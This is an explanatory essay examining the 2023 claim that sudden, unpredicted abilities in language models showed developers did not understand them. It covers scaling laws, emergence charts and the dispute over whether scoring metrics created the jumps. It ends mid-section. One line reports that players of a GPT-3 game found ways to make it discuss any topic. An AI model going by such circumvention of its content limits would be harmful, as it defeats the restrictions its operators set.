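# Unpredicted abilities in language models as evidence, in 2023, that developers did not understand them

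## The argument of early 2023 and the ideas it relies on

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar to the public. In the months that followed, several critics argued that companies did not understand the models they had built. They cited reports that larger models could do tasks that smaller ones failed at, that nobody had announced in advance when this change would come, and that some skills were discovered only when millions of people were already using the models.

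Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin made this argument in a talk called "The AI Dilemma". They had co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and were known until then mostly for their warnings about social media. An open letter that asked AI companies to pause their largest training runs made a similar charge in one sentence. Both the talk and the letter rely on ideas about how developers train and test models.

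### How developers train and test a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given any stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a huge set of adjustable numbers that start out more or less random. During training, a program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Nobody writes in a rule of grammar or a method for adding numbers. If the trained model can add, it is because parameters that were adjusted to predict text turned out to work for addition too.

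Developers track a model's progress by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. For one token, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Averaging the loss over a large amount of text gives one number for the whole model, without separate figures for arithmetic, chemistry or Persian.

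Much of the 2023 argument relied on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and the English Wikipedia. They also trained seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens. Claims that a skill appeared suddenly are based on comparisons between models in a series like this one.

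A model's size usually means its number of parameters. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic done in training, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The GPT-3 version with 2.7 billion parameters took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to train. RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million parameters, took roughly the same amount because it processed far more text during training. A graph of skill against size can therefore differ somewhat from a graph of skill against compute.

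Loss turns out to be remarkably regular. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that it falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data or compute, provided that nothing else is holding the model back. Researchers call a fitted formula of this kind a scaling law. A common form is

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the compute, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but does not cross, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to results from models they have already trained. The exponent α tends to be small. If it were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the loss above the floor, and a thousand times the compute about 29%. The formula describes a pattern in data and comes with no guarantee; *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem.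 Still, when Brown and colleagues extended the trend by another factor of a hundred in compute, they found only small deviations. So by 2020 developers had good reason to expect a particular loss from a larger model. What they could expect it to *do* is another matter, and the 2023 dispute is about that.

To find out what a model can do, researchers give it a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a rule, called the metric, for scoring the answers. The exact match metric, for instance, awards a point only if the whole answer is right. Scores can also depend heavily on the prompt, the text that a tester gives the model. On WebQuestions, a benchmark of factual questions, GPT-3 scored 14.4% from an instruction alone, 25.3% when the prompt included one solved example, and 41.5% when it included several, a method called few-shot prompting. The model's parameters were the same in all three runs.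 A low score can therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that the tester has not found a good prompt.

### From GPT-3 to the Stanford preprint

ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by January 2023, according to Murray (2023). Harris and Raskin spoke to a private gathering of technologists in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, the date given on the page that accompanies their recording, the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) put the model's score on a simulated bar exam at around the top 10% of test takers, and that of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in the bottom 10%. The company did not disclose the model's size or training compute, citing competition and safety. The open letter is dated 22 March, and on 28 April three Stanford researchers posted a preprint disputing that the sudden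 skills were real.

The talk came five days before GPT-4 was released, and its examples of unexpected skills concern earlier models: GPT-3 and its relatives, ChatGPT, and a model from Google. Most of its audience encountered it later, through the podcast edition that the Center for Humane Technology released on 24 March or the recording it posted on 5 April, which has received more than three million views. The podcast's introduction, on the page for *The AI Dilemma* (2023), opens with GPT-4 and the remark "We don't yet understand its capabilities", so a listener could easily have mistaken the examples that followed for findings about GPT-4.

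### What the talk and the letter claimed

Surprising skills are one part of Harris and Raskin's argument, which began with three rules: a new technology brings new responsibilities, a technology that confers power starts a race, and a race without coordination ends in tragedy. Their precedent was social media, whose engineers had set out to maximise engagement and had not foreseen addiction or polarisation. They saw large language models as a repeat of this, but faster, because researchers in vision, speech and text had converged since 2017 on one kind of model, the transformer, and an advance in one field now carried over to the others.

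They then explained why they thought this technology was different in kind. Harris said that pushing more electricity through a system doesn't give it new capacities, but making a language model bigger may. He and Raskin coined the name "Gollem-class AIs", after the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life with powers its maker did not put in. Raskin reported that experts admit they do not know how, when or why the models' capabilities appear. The examples were arithmetic, answering questions in Persian, theory of mind (working out what another person is thinking) and research-level chemistry. He said of arithmetic, "No one can actually predict when that'll happen." Harris added that researchers he and Raskin had spoken to said nobody has "the technology to know what else is in these models".

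The talk names only one of these experts, Jeff Dean, then a leading figure in Google's AI research. Harris quoted him as saying that there are "few compelling explanations for why such abilities emerge". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) has sixteen authors, including Dean, and is on the speakers' list of sources. The quotation supports less than the talk drew from it, because it concerns why abilities appear, not whether anyone can forecast them, and because "few" explanations does not mean none.

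Harris's remark about missing technology conflates two ways of learning what a model can do. Interpretability research aims to explain a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Elicitation tests the model from outside with different prompts, tools or light further training. Elicitation already existed in March 2023, and the talk's own examples came from it, but it could not produce a complete list of a model's abilities. A tester can show that a skill is present, but after a failure there is always another prompt to try, as the WebQuestions scores suggest. Harris's statement is reasonable if it means that developers could not get a complete list, but wrong if it means that they had no way of finding out anything.

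Raskin also cited a forecasting error. He said that in 2021 professional forecasters competing for a share of $30,000 had estimated that AI would reach 52% accuracy on competition mathematics in four years, and that it passed 50% in less than one. This differs from the arithmetic case as he described it, because the forecasters expected the skill but were wrong about when it would arrive.

Harris and Raskin concluded that companies should slow the public release of large language models, but said explicitly that research could continue. They compared the models with drugs and aircraft, which makers must test before the public uses them. If engineers do not know what capacities a system will have, Harris argued, the public may presume that it is unsafe until its makers show otherwise. The talk's case for placing the burden of proof on the companies therefore depends on the claim that engineers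 lack this knowledge.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), went further in its demands. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. Harris and Raskin both signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. It describes the labs as racing to build digital minds that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control", and calls for a step back from "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".

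The sentence about creators has no footnote, although the letter has several elsewhere. One of them cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which the company describes forecasting some of that model's results before training had finished, so the word "predict" in the letter is too broad. However, the letter is more careful than the talk, because it lists understanding and prediction as separate failings, while the talk blurs the two.

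The Stanford reply disputed the term "emergent". Wei and colleagues (2022) had defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's preprint, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the researchers' choice of metric had produced the apparent jumps. *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, set the preprint against the open letter. It quotes Schaeffer as saying of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, that "we should be able to see it coming". Quanta Magazine (2024) reported that other scientists thought the preprint explained away only part of the phenomenon.

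### Three claims of fact and one inference

The talk, the letter and the preprint do not always make the same argument. Between them, they make three factual claims: that abilities appeared abruptly as models grew, that nobody forecast them, and that people found them only after release. These claims often appear together, but one can be true without the others.

A hypothetical company trains four models, each ten times the size of the one before, and releases the largest. The skill is solving crossword clues. In each of the three histories in the table, only one of the claims is true.

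| True claim | Scores, smallest to largest model | Forecast for the largest | First test of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0%, 0%, 0%, 70% | 70%, by the company | Before release |
| Unforecast | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% | None | Before release |
| Found late | 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% | 70%, by an outside researcher | After release |

The top row is possible, even though no one could infer a score of 70 from three zeros alone, because the company might have seen an earlier family of models jump at the same size. In the middle row, the scores climb so evenly that anyone could have made the forecast by extending the line, but no one did. In the bottom row, the outsider tested the three smaller models and published an estimate, while the company didn't think of crosswords until its customers did.

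Each claim needs different evidence. To show that an ability appeared abruptly, one has to compare scores from a series of models and examine the metric. To show that nobody forecast it, one has to search what people wrote before the model existed, and separate cases where forecasters failed from cases where no one tried. Wei and colleagues made a narrower claim than either of these. They wrote that one cannot predict an emergent ability *simply by extrapolating* from the performance of smaller models, which leaves open whether some other method would work. To show that an ability was discovered late, one has to compare the date of the model's release with the date of the first successful test.

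Schaeffer and colleagues draw part of this distinction themselves. Their abstract lists "sharpness" and "unpredictability" as two separate reasons why emergent abilities attracted interest. It does not mention late discovery, which an argument about metrics could not address, because a company that never runs a test will not know the score, however smooth the curve. The talk's examples divide the same way. The speakers used arithmetic and Persian to show abruptness and failed prediction. They included chemistry and theory of mind mainly because people noticed those abilities late, and by their own account theory of mind had improved in stages over several years.

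Unlike the three earlier observations, the claim that developers do not understand their models is an inference. It needs a premise that neither the talk nor the letter states, roughly that people who understood a system would have known beforehand what it could do. The crossword example shows why this premise needs its own argument. The company may have failed to test its model out of carelessness, which knowing more about how the model works would not have prevented. And the outsider correctly estimated 70% by extending a line, without knowing anything about how the model solves a clue.

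## Jumps in test scores as models grew

A year before Harris and Raskin's talk, employees of Anthropic, an AI company, wrote in a paper that language models gain abilities abruptly, so the idea did not originate with the AI companies' critics. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argued that developers can forecast a large model's loss but not which specific abilities it will have. Tom Brown and Ben Mann, who co-wrote it, had also been the first two names on the GPT-3 paper.

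A model's overall loss can be predictable even when its individual skills are not, because loss is an average over every kind of text, and any one skill takes up a tiny part of it. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 0.1 in a larger model. The probability the model assigns to the right answer rises from under 1% to about 90%, but its average loss falls by only about 0.00005, too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to weather, where a season's average is easier to forecast than a particular day.

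They gave three examples of abrupt change: three-digit addition, a test of general knowledge, and the writing of computer programs by Google models. The share of the Google models' programs that solved a given problem improved very little as the models grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% at 68 billion parameters to 13% at 138 billion. They also warned that people may not discover a skill until somebody happens to type the right input. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, had found ways to make it discuss any topic. So by early 2022 a developer had published all three factual claims that the critics would make in 2023.

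BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of over 200 benchmarks, provided more data that year. Wei and colleagues combined its results with those of earlier papers, and most of the charts people cited in 2023 come from their survey.

### How to read the charts

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. To find such abilities, they plotted each model's test score against the compute used to train it. They looked for scores that stayed close to the level of random guessing up to some amount of compute and then rose well above it. Guessing earns about 0% when the model has to write out a number, 25% on questions with four options and 50% on yes-or-no questions.

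Two of the authors sorted all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand in this way, and acknowledged that "near-random" is partly a matter of judgement. They classed 67 tasks, about a third, as emergent. On another 58, scores rose smoothly with model size, and on 45 no model did better than chance. The remaining 40 fitted none of these groups, often because the results were too noisy or unrelated to size. The authors found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent, and were surprised that arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks.

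The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by the same factor. This is sensible because developers plan their models in multiples, but it makes late growth look more sudden than it would on a linear scale.

### Three-digit arithmetic

Brown and colleagues at OpenAI had noticed the jump in arithmetic when they first tested GPT-3. They gave each model 2,000 random problems of each type, with some solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. The next largest, with 13 billion, got 8%, and those with fewer than 6 billion got less than 1%, according to Ganguli and colleagues.

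Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 addition problems and found only 17, so the largest model had not simply memorised the sums. Its wrong answers included mistakes such as failing to carry a 1, which suggested that it was attempting the calculation.

Wei and colleagues used a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP (13 billion parameters). Google's LaMDA models stayed close to zero until about 10²³ FLOP (68 billion parameters).

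These thresholds mark the smallest models to score above the floor, and models that size still could not do arithmetic reliably. Wei and colleagues also give 13 billion parameters as the threshold for three-digit addition in OpenAI's original test, but the model of that size still got 92% of the problems wrong.

The "hockey stick" shape also depends on the logarithmic axis, and on an ordinary scale it would be close to a straight line. If scores were proportional to the number of parameters, and a model with 175 billion scored 80%, then one with 13 billion would score about 6% and one with 2.7 billion just over 1%. The actual scores were 8% and under 1%. But a developer who had only the small models' scores had no particular reason to forecast proportional growth.

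Raskin told his audience that models fail at arithmetic again and again until "boom", they can do it. That description fits the scores only if arithmetic is treated as a single skill, because models had to be larger to do longer sums. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model already solved about half of the two-digit problems. The largest model got 100% on two-digit addition, but only 25–26% on four-digit problems and 9–10% on five-digit ones.

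Whether an ability appeared suddenly as models grew also depended on the test. Wei and colleagues listed five BIG-Bench tasks named "simple arithmetic", or variants of it, among those that improved smoothly. They noted that another task, named just "arithmetic", emerged at 1 billion parameters, so there was no one size at which language models learned to add.

Raskin also said that the models on his slide, GPT and one from Google, differed only in their number of parameters. That is true of GPT-3, whose eight versions all processed 300 billion tokens in training, but not of the Google model if it was LaMDA, as the description suggests. The 29-billion-parameter LaMDA, which still scored near zero, had processed 132 billion tokens, while the 69-billion-parameter version, where the rise began, had processed 292 billion. Model size alone therefore can't explain the rise.

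### Persian questions

Raskin gave a second, more surprising example in the talk. He said that developers train a model on text in many languages, "but then you only train them to answer questions in English", and that at some size it begins to answer in Persian as well.

The Persian test in Wei and colleagues' survey used models that had been through ordinary training on text, with no further training on answering questions in English or any other language. The models had to answer questions in Persian, given two solved examples in the prompt and whatever Persian their training data contained.

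Training data seems to have mattered a great deal. The largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models stayed near chance on Persian questions. PaLM, a later Google family, rose above chance at 62 billion parameters, even though that model was smaller than the other two and had used less training compute. Wei and colleagues concluded that the skill needed PaLM's training data as well as a model of that size. They mentioned PaLM's larger share of multilingual text as one possible reason it did better on this and 13 other tasks. Nobody had tested the differences between the models one by one, because this would have cost too much.

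An earlier passage of their survey is confusing on this point because it groups Persian with arithmetic as skills that emerged at about the same scale. Their appendix correctly lists Persian among the tasks that emerged only with PaLM. A reader who stopped at the earlier passage could easily conclude that size alone had produced the skill.

So Raskin's comment on the Persian result, "No one knows why", goes too far. The researchers could not fully explain the result, but they had found one contributing factor, of a kind one would expect to help with Persian.

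### The 57-subject test

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics. Random guessing scores 25%. Wei and colleagues compared GPT-3 with Gopher and Chinchilla, two model families from the AI company DeepMind. In all three families, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while the largest did much better. The largest Gopher model reached 60%.

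This example is less likely to be a quirk of one task, because the score is an average over 57 subjects. It also shows that the number of parameters is a poor threshold for when scores jump. Chinchilla's largest model has 70 billion parameters and Gopher's has 280 billion, but both scored far above chance. They used almost the same training compute, because Chinchilla processed about four times as much text. The gains from the second-largest to the largest model were biggest in the humanities and social sciences and smallest in science and mathematics. This fits Wei and colleagues' suggestion that larger models may do better on such tests partly because they can store more facts.

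### Word in Context: a wrong guess by developers

In the Word in Context benchmark (WiC), a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, one question uses "outfitter" in a sentence about supplying a safari and in another about buying boots, and the official answer is that the meanings differ. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing gets 50%.

GPT-3 failed completely, with its largest model scoring 49.4% on the official test when given 32 solved examples in the prompt. Brown and colleagues tried several other ways of putting the question, but none worked well. They noticed that GPT-3 was also weak on other tasks that involved comparing two pieces of text.

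Brown and colleagues thought the model's design might be responsible. GPT-3 is an autoregressive model, which reads text from left to right and learns to predict the next token. A bidirectional model can use the words on both sides of a gap, and developers often train it to restore damaged text, which is called a denoising objective. This might help with tasks that require looking back and forth between two sentences. BERT-Large, an older bidirectional model, scored 69.6% on WiC, but it had extra training for the task, while GPT-3 had only the examples in its prompt. Brown and colleagues recommended building a bidirectional model as large as GPT-3. They also warned that simply scaling up language models might run into the limits of the training objective.

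Google then trained PaLM, which also processed text from left to right to predict the next token and had none of the major design changes that the GPT-3 team had proposed. The largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. According to Wei and colleagues, it scored clearly above chance on WiC when given one solved example, and did much better than the 62-billion-parameter version.

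This case is the survey's best evidence that developers did not understand their models. With addition, they had made no forecast. Here GPT-3's developers offered an explanation for a specific failure, and PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, then succeeded without the bidirectional design they thought might help. But they had called it only "a possible explanation", and PaLM's result refutes just part of it, by showing that a bidirectional design was not necessary. Such a design might still have helped, and a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size might have passed WiC with much less compute than PaLM needed.

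The success also came less suddenly than the chart suggests. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), published a few months before PaLM, describes another left-to-right model, built by Microsoft and Nvidia. It scored 51.25% on WiC with one solved example in the prompt, barely better than guessing, but 58.46% with several. GPT-3 had reached about 55% with several examples on the practice portion of the benchmark, although its advantage over guessing disappeared on the official test. Wei and colleagues plotted only one-example scores, so their chart leaves out these early signs of progress.

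### How sharp the jumps were

A chart can show only that a jump happened somewhere between one model and the next larger one. Large models are expensive to train, and most developers had trained only a few sizes. The table uses the training figures that Wei and colleagues collected.

| Family | Number of sizes | Two largest models (parameters) | Increase in compute between them |
|---|---|---|---|
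| GPT-3 | 8 | 13 billion, 175 billion | 14-fold |
| LaMDA | 13 | 69 billion, 137 billion | 5-fold |
| Gopher | 4 | 7.1 billion, 280 billion | 43-fold |
| Chinchilla | 4 | 7.1 billion, 70 billion | 66-fold |
| PaLM | 3 | 62 billion, 540 billion | 9-fold |

Gopher's MMLU score rose from about 25% to 60% between two neighbouring points on the chart, but the second model had used 43 times as much compute. Nobody had trained a Gopher model in between, so the score might have jumped somewhere in that gap or climbed steadily, by a little over 20 points for every tenfold increase in compute. Either way, the trend changed, since the smaller Gopher models had stayed at chance while their compute grew 17-fold. The LaMDA models are the most closely spaced in size, but their amount of training text also varied, as the arithmetic case showed.

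The thresholds also differ between model families. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model and the 29-billion-parameter LaMDA model were trained with almost exactly the same compute, 2.3 × 10²² FLOP. On the BIG-Bench arithmetic test, the GPT-3 model's score had begun to rise and the LaMDA model's had not. This weakens any forecast that relies on a threshold observed in another developer's models.

The scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, as Wei and colleagues pointed out. One Google team found that training a model to follow written instructions helped only at 68 billion parameters or more. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. Wei and colleagues also counted techniques as emergent if they helped only large models, as chain-of-thought prompting did.

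The remark about "few compelling explanations" that Harris credited to Jeff Dean is a sentence from this survey, without its last words, "in the way they do". Immediately after that sentence, the survey suggests some partial explanations. A problem that takes many steps may need a model with at least that many layers of computation, and questions about facts may need enough parameters to store the facts. The survey also suggests that the scoring may be partly responsible, because a test that accepts only perfect answers can hide gradual progress.

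They checked this last idea on six BIG-Bench tasks, including arithmetic and unscrambling words, on which LaMDA's scores had jumped. They measured the model's loss on the right answer instead of counting right answers. On all six tasks, the loss was already improving among the smaller models, whose scores were still at chance. For instance, if the probability a model gives the correct sum rises from 0.01% to 1%, its loss on that sum falls from 9.2 to 4.6, but it still outputs a wrong answer that it gives a higher probability.

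So the smaller models were improving even though the scores did not reflect it. In the three tasks where the model had to write out its answer, the loss also began to fall faster at about the point where the score began to rise sharply. In the other three, which were multiple-choice, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options fell together until they separated at a certain model size. Wei and colleagues could see these changes only in hindsight, and they wrote that the loss gave them no straightforward way to predict when a score would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues later made a stronger argument, summarised in Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), that a different metric can turn an abrupt jump into smooth and predictable improvement.

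## The argument that the scoring created the jumps

Wei and colleagues had treated the scoring as a partial explanation of the jumps, but Schaeffer and colleagues argued that it was the main one. They proposed that a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily with size, and that the metric turns this into a jump in the score. They also named two contributing causes: small tests miss small models' low but nonzero success rates, and developers had trained too few large models to show how scores got from low to high.

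In the abstract of their first preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called existing claims of emergent abilities "creations of the researcher's analyses". In the conference version, published later in 2023, they cautioned that they were not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Newspaper-style summaries of the work tend to omit this caution.

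### How steady improvement becomes a jump

The derivation starts from scaling laws. Suppose that within a family of models, the loss per token falls as the number of parameters N grows:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so a larger N gives a lower loss. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth fall would do. Because the loss is a negative logarithm, the chance of getting one token right is

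p(N) = exp(−loss(N))

Now suppose the right answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. If the model's chance on each token does not depend on how it did on the others, the chances multiply:

exact match ≈ p(N)^L

Token edit distance gives partial credit instead, by counting the token changes, insertions and deletions needed to turn the model's answer into the right one. If the answer has the right length, the expected count is about L × (1 − p(N)), which falls in a straight line as p(N) rises. The table compares the two metrics for a five-token answer.

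| Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.11 | 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising p, the chance of getting each token right, from 50% to 70% removes an average of one wrong token from a five-token answer, and so does raising it from 70% to 90%. But the exact-match score rises 14 points in the first case and 42 in the second. The effect is larger for longer answers. With 20 tokens, a model scores less than 0.1% when p is 70% and 67% when p is 98%.

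GPT-3's improvement on three-digit addition looks less dramatic when measured per token. If every answer were three tokens long, the 13-billion-parameter model's score of 8% would mean that it got each token right about 43% of the time, and the largest model's 80% would mean about 93%. That is still a large improvement, but the smaller model no longer looks unable to add.

Multiple-choice tests distort progress in a different way, because a model gets a point only if it gives the right answer the highest probability. Suppose four successively larger models give the right answer to a two-option question probabilities of 46%, 49%, 52% and 55%. Their scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, improves evenly, from 0.29 to 0.26, 0.23 and 0.20. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the general form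 of this argument, in which a hidden score rises with the logarithm of model size and the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. But a benchmark's average over many questions will jump only if the model passes the threshold on many of them at about the same size.

The number of questions matters too. If a model's true exact-match rate is 0.2%, it will score zero on a test of 100 questions about 82% of the time (0.998^100 ≈ 0.82), and a chart will show no ability. On 2,000 questions, the number Brown and colleagues used for each type of sum, the same model would get four right on average and score zero only about 2% of the time.

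### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on arithmetic, using the four sizes of GPT-3 then available through OpenAI's API: 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, scores jumped with model size when the answer was four or five digits long. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, scores rose steadily instead, a difference that only the change of metric could explain.

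They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance on exact match. As the formula predicts, exact match fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, while the number of wrong tokens grew roughly in proportion to length.

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) were not convinced by the charts, because the rescored curves have irregularities and Schaeffer and colleagues gave no error bounds or statistical test for the match between their formula and the data. They also objected to the logarithmic vertical axis on the chart with the extra questions. On such an axis, a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same space as a rise from 0.1% to 1%, so a large jump can look like part of a steady trend.

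The small number of models is a further problem. The largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so neither the original charts nor the rescored ones can show whether the improvement between those two sizes was sudden or steady.

For the second test, Schaeffer and colleagues used BIG-Bench, because they had no access to most of the other models in the debate. They calculated an "emergence score", which divides the total change in a model family's results by the typical change from one size to the next. A high score means that most of the change came in one or two steps. Of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice scoring accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities.

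That percentage is weak evidence unless we know what share of BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most do, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) described the other 8% as abilities that remain emergent, but those jumps may not be real either, because they may have appeared under another sharp metric. Schaeffer and colleagues list ROUGE-L-Sum, which measures overlap between texts, as one such metric.

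Berti and colleagues also questioned the threshold for the emergence score. They report that Schaeffer and colleagues required a score above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get an emergence score of only 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. Such a strict threshold makes emergence look rarer.

The more direct evidence from BIG-Bench concerns LaMDA, whose outputs were public. Schaeffer and colleagues chose tasks on which LaMDA's performance had jumped under multiple-choice scoring, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. Berti and colleagues count three tasks for which they showed this.

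Schaeffer and colleagues added a statistical warning. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, so anyone searching it for jumps is likely to find some by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million, but their own figures multiply to 88,000.)

In the third test, they tried to create jumps on purpose. They chose image models because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden abilities there. One experiment used small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and with a suitable cutoff the networks appeared to gain the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. In another experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters. Their accuracy on single characters rose gradually,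 but their score rose sharply when a model had to classify several characters correctly to earn a point.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump without any sudden change in the model, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way. The most striking charts of Persian questions, MMLU and Word in Context showed results for PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. Their developers kept these models private, so Schaeffer and colleagues could not test them.

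### Two weak assumptions

The formula p^L assumes that errors on different tokens are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that this is false, but defend the assumption because the resulting curves resemble the published ones. The formula also assumes that a model has the same chance of error on every token, and they say in an appendix that it does not.

Errors tend to occur together because one fault can make several digits wrong. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, but a model that adds each column correctly and never carries a 1 will answer 9,614, which has two wrong digits. In the extreme case, a model either knows the method and gets every digit right, or doesn't know it and gets every digit wrong. If it succeeds on half of all sums, its exact-match score is 50%, not the 3% that the formula gives for five tokens. Exact match and token edit distance would then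 trace the same curve, so changing the metric could not remove a jump.

GPT-3 was evidently not at that extreme, because its accuracy on longer answers fell roughly as the formula predicts. But arithmetic was a favourable case for the argument. The metric explains less about a skill that depends on finding one method and using it throughout.

The assumption that loss falls smoothly is a more serious problem. Scaling laws support it for the average loss over all text, but the formula uses the loss on the answers to a particular task. A skill can improve suddenly without visibly affecting the average, as the case of rare sums showed. If the loss on four-digit sums dropped suddenly at a certain model size, p would jump, and so would any reasonable metric. Only measuring the loss on each task can settle whether this happens.

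### What the critics replied

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei accepted that some jumps become smooth under another metric but argued that they still mattered. In his example, someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is no use, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary.

Token edit distance is a strange measure of arithmetic because it does not measure numerical closeness. Berti and colleagues note that a model that gives 2,724 as the sum of 4,237 and 5,487 has only one wrong digit but is out by 7,000. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* explains the case for partial credit by saying that 376 is a better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. But token edit distance would give 978 the same credit as 376, since each differs from the right answer, 378, by one digit.

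Still, Wei's reply concerns the importance of the jump, not its cause. Boaz Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, compared a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases steadily with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. A coach who recorded only clearances would be wrong to conclude that the athlete's jumping ability had suddenly changed, but the athlete can now finish a race.

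Barak argued that many useful tasks are like this, because they consist of a chain of steps and one mistake can ruin the result. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each right 95% of the time, it will complete the task 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 61% of the time. People who rely on the finished work, or fear it, will rightly see a sudden change. A smooth curve for single steps therefore refutes the idea that a sudden change in use must come from a sudden change inside the model, but it does not refute claims about what larger models can suddenly be used for.

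Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the Stanford researchers had not explained how to predict which metrics would show abrupt improvement, or when. The first part of this criticism is a little unfair, because the researchers did identify the kinds of metric that produce jumps, and their formula shows that longer answers will produce sharper jumps. But Li was right about timing. The formula predicts when a jump will come only if someone can already forecast p for the task, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not show how to do that.

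Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made the testable objection that some jumps remain even when the model has to predict only one token or when the metric is continuous. The explanation based on p^L does not apply in either case.

Wei cited a BIG-Bench task involving the phonetic alphabet, on which the loss itself bends sharply at a certain model size. He also cited a task on which several partial-credit metrics all rose at the same point. Berti and colleagues list four tasks of this kind, including translation between French and English.

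The translation result is weaker evidence than it appears because the jump is in BLEU, a metric that counts runs of words shared with a reference translation. Although BLEU gives partial credit, Schaeffer and colleagues showed in simulations that it falls steeply when errors become slightly more common, and that a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four words. A bend in the loss, as in Wei's phonetic example, is much harder to attribute to scoring.

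### Whether jumps survive smoother scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. They saved copies during training and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They plotted the scores against each model's average loss on its training text, rather than against its size. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

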